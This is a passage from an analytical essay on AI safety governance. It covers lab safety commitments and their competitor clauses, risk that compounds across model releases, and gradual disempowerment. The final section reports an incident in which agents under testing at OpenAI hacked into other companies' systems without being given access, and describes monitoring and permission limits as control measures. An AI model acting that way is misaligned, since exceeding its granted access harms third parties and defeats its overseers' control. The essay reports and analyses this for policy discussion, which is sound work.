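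*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes four international agreements that Amodei listed from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could also agree to test models before release, limit how fast AI improves itself, or substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

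Others object to who would set the limits. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules, with a waiver from the antitrust laws that normally stop competitors from making such deals. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere would not be one of those companies, but he could still be right, because a limit on how fast the leaders advance could also protect their lead.

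Some checking may be possible without a treaty. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that such arrangements remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies settle and publish the details.

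By December the companies had not visibly slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new top models in November. Neither had necessarily broken its word, since Altman had said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders can't observe how fast progress could otherwise have been, so they can't tell whether a company has kept a promise like this.

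A later proposal from OpenAI would be easier to check. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and OpenAI would use its measure of how well a model predicts text as one common yardstick. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every leading developer to agree.

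### Promises that depend on competitors

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

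Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those at its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

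These promises don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. For cases like this, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has a competitor clause. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements, a statement that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). The technology news site The Decoder notes that OpenAI may do so only if the adjustment does not increase the overall level of risk.

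A company can meet that condition more easily for misuse than for misalignment. Criminals who already have a rival's unguarded model gain little from a second one that is no better, so weaker safeguards on the second may add little harm. But each developer can have its own accident, so a rival's carelessness does not justify weaker protection against accidents. If one developer has a 1% chance a year of a catastrophic loss of control, ten such developers have a 9.6% chance a year of at least one, assuming the accidents are independent.

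Conditional promises have some advantages. A company that would give way under pressure is more honest if it admits this in advance, and a promise to match careful rivals rewards them for being careful. Written policies were also a poor guide to what companies did in 2026. OpenAI paused even though it had reserved the right to relax its requirements, while Anthropic, which had once promised to pause if necessary, decided that it didn't need to.

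Smaller changes can matter when they come just before a rule takes effect. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to keep out. It argued that the dangers at that level did not depend on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Two months earlier, it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of safeguards before building models that needed the level below. Not every revision loosened the policy; in April 2026, Anthropic gave its trustees the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

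### Ten steps of 10%

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in under three years. Apart from the rewrite of February 2026, most versions made modest changes to the one before. Small increases in risk can likewise add up over a series of models, and they grow faster when the limit on each increase is a percentage.

Suppose a developer judges each model by marginal risk and accepts any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk of the last one. After *n* releases that each add the full 10%, the risk has grown by a factor of 1.1^*n*.

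| Release | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 4th | 10% | 46% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 8th | 10% | 114% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |

If each release adds 10% to the risk, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6, though no single increase looks large. Two companies can produce the same result by taking turns, each comparing its new model with the other's latest. Each company then makes only five of the ten releases and can truthfully say that none of its own added more than 10%.

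In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains why people who would reject a large change may allow it in pieces. He calls this small change tolerance. People have limited time, so they sensibly ignore changes that seem minor, and they may leave minor decisions to officials but would insist on a say in major ones. Many people also prefer a compromise to either extreme, and each step that society accepts shifts what counts as the middle. Much of this behaviour is reasonable at every step, so pointing out a fallacy won't stop it.

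His account fits public discussion of AI quite well. Reviewers compare a new model with last month's models, because that is what customers want to know. Hardly anyone has a reason to compare it with models from 2023.

There is nevertheless a good case for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for models whose weights anyone can download. Some of the research it reviews showed that a model could supply hazardous information, but not how much of that information people could already find with a search engine. The paper proposes that an assessor identify a specific threat, work out how serious it already is and how well existing defences deal with it, and only then look for evidence of what the model adds. The assessor should also ask how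 easily people could defend against the added risk. A regulator who skipped this comparison might ban a useful model without reducing the danger.

A marginal comparison can't show how far the total risk has risen, so a developer also needs a fixed baseline. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for novel biological weapons, which compares what a team could do with the model to what the same team could do with only the best AI of 2023. In the invented example, a limit of 50% above the starting risk would allow four releases and stop the fifth.

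Relying only on a fixed baseline is the opposite mistake, because once rivals had published models beyond the limit, a developer would have to withhold a model that added almost no risk. It is better to use both comparisons. When risk passes a fixed limit, society needs stronger defences, and the marginal comparison helps to decide whether withholding the next model should be one of them. Governments would probably have to track total risk against the fixed limit, since no single company is responsible for all of it.

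### Harm that builds up without a line

A fixed baseline helps only if people know which risks to add up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an accumulative catastrophe, which no test of a single model would reveal. Many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, weaken society and make one another worse. Eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Most warnings instead concern what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which an event such as a takeover by a superintelligence causes the catastrophe.

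Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose AI does 5 points of damage to institutions every year, people repair a fixed share of the total damage every year, and society becomes fragile at 50 points. If people repair a quarter of the damage each year, it levels off at 5/0.25, or 20 points, and society never becomes fragile. If they repair only a twentieth, the damage heads towards 100 points and passes 50 in the fourteenth year.

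An accumulative catastrophe would still involve a threshold, but that threshold would be a state of society, not a level of model capability. So even if the usual threshold argument failed because no model ever became dangerous by itself, its conclusion could still be true.

Kasirzadeh's account is very hard to test. Societies have survived propaganda, crime and mass unemployment, often several at once, and people usually respond more vigorously as a problem gets worse. If almost any social harm can count as contributing to an existential catastrophe, the account also gives little help in choosing which harms to tackle first. A persuasive version would have to identify particular harms that make one another worse and show that they are doing damage faster than societies are repairing it.

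Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, the people in charge lose some of their practical reasons to keep everyone else satisfied. Voting and consumer choice would remain, but people would have less bargaining power to back them up.

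The process does not require any AI system to seek power. A company replaces staff because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its offices because machines cost less. Changes in one area can weaken resistance in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on persuading governments not to protect workers. There is no obvious point at which to stop, because each decision to hand work over to AI may benefit the person who makes it.

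One objection is that AI systems that do what their owners want could warn them of the danger and help them prevent it. This is a serious problem for the argument, though perhaps not a decisive one. A manager whose AI adviser correctly predicts a bad outcome for society may still have to automate or go out of business. Good advice helps individuals much more than it helps a group in which each member gains by doing what harms them all.

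People who own shares in AI companies might also keep plenty of power. A minority would then rule everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. That would be a different disaster, and not clearly a better one for most people. It is also uncertain when people would lose their influence, because nobody knows how much an economy must still depend on human work for them to keep it. A fall in workers' share of national income might give some warning, but that share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

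### Power, access and adaptation

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), makes the most thorough case for calm. They distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world, which depends on the tools, money and authority that people give it. If capability alone doesn't cause harm, people don't have to stop capability from rising. They can limit a system's permissions, monitor what it does and build in ways to shut it off, as they already do with other risky machines.

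Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because organisations and laws change at a human pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, since owners had to redesign them around it. A similarly slow spread of AI would give society time to adapt. They would use that time to build resilience, meaning defences that work whoever has the technology, such as filters that stop phishing emails however criminals write them. They distrust attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of the few who held it failed.

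Some events in 2026 support them. After the July incident, OpenAI mostly changed what its models could access. It isolated them more strictly, cut many of them off from the internet and extended its monitoring, then resumed training.

The same incident also shows that the distinction between capability and power is weak for hacking, which lets an agent gain power directly. The agents hacked into other companies' systems without anyone giving them access. Slow adoption didn't help either, because the agents were still being tested and had no customers yet. Criminals don't have to wait for laws or company procedures to change before using a new hacking ability. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best models, society will have months to adapt to such an ability, rather than the decades it had for electricity.

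Limiting permissions is still one of the best precautions available, but an agent that can't run code, search the web or use a company's files is much less useful. OpenAI knew that its strongest models could be dangerous when they had tools, and it had been monitoring the training runs it considered riskiest. But it didn't extend the monitoring to every training run and test that gave such models tools until after the break-in.
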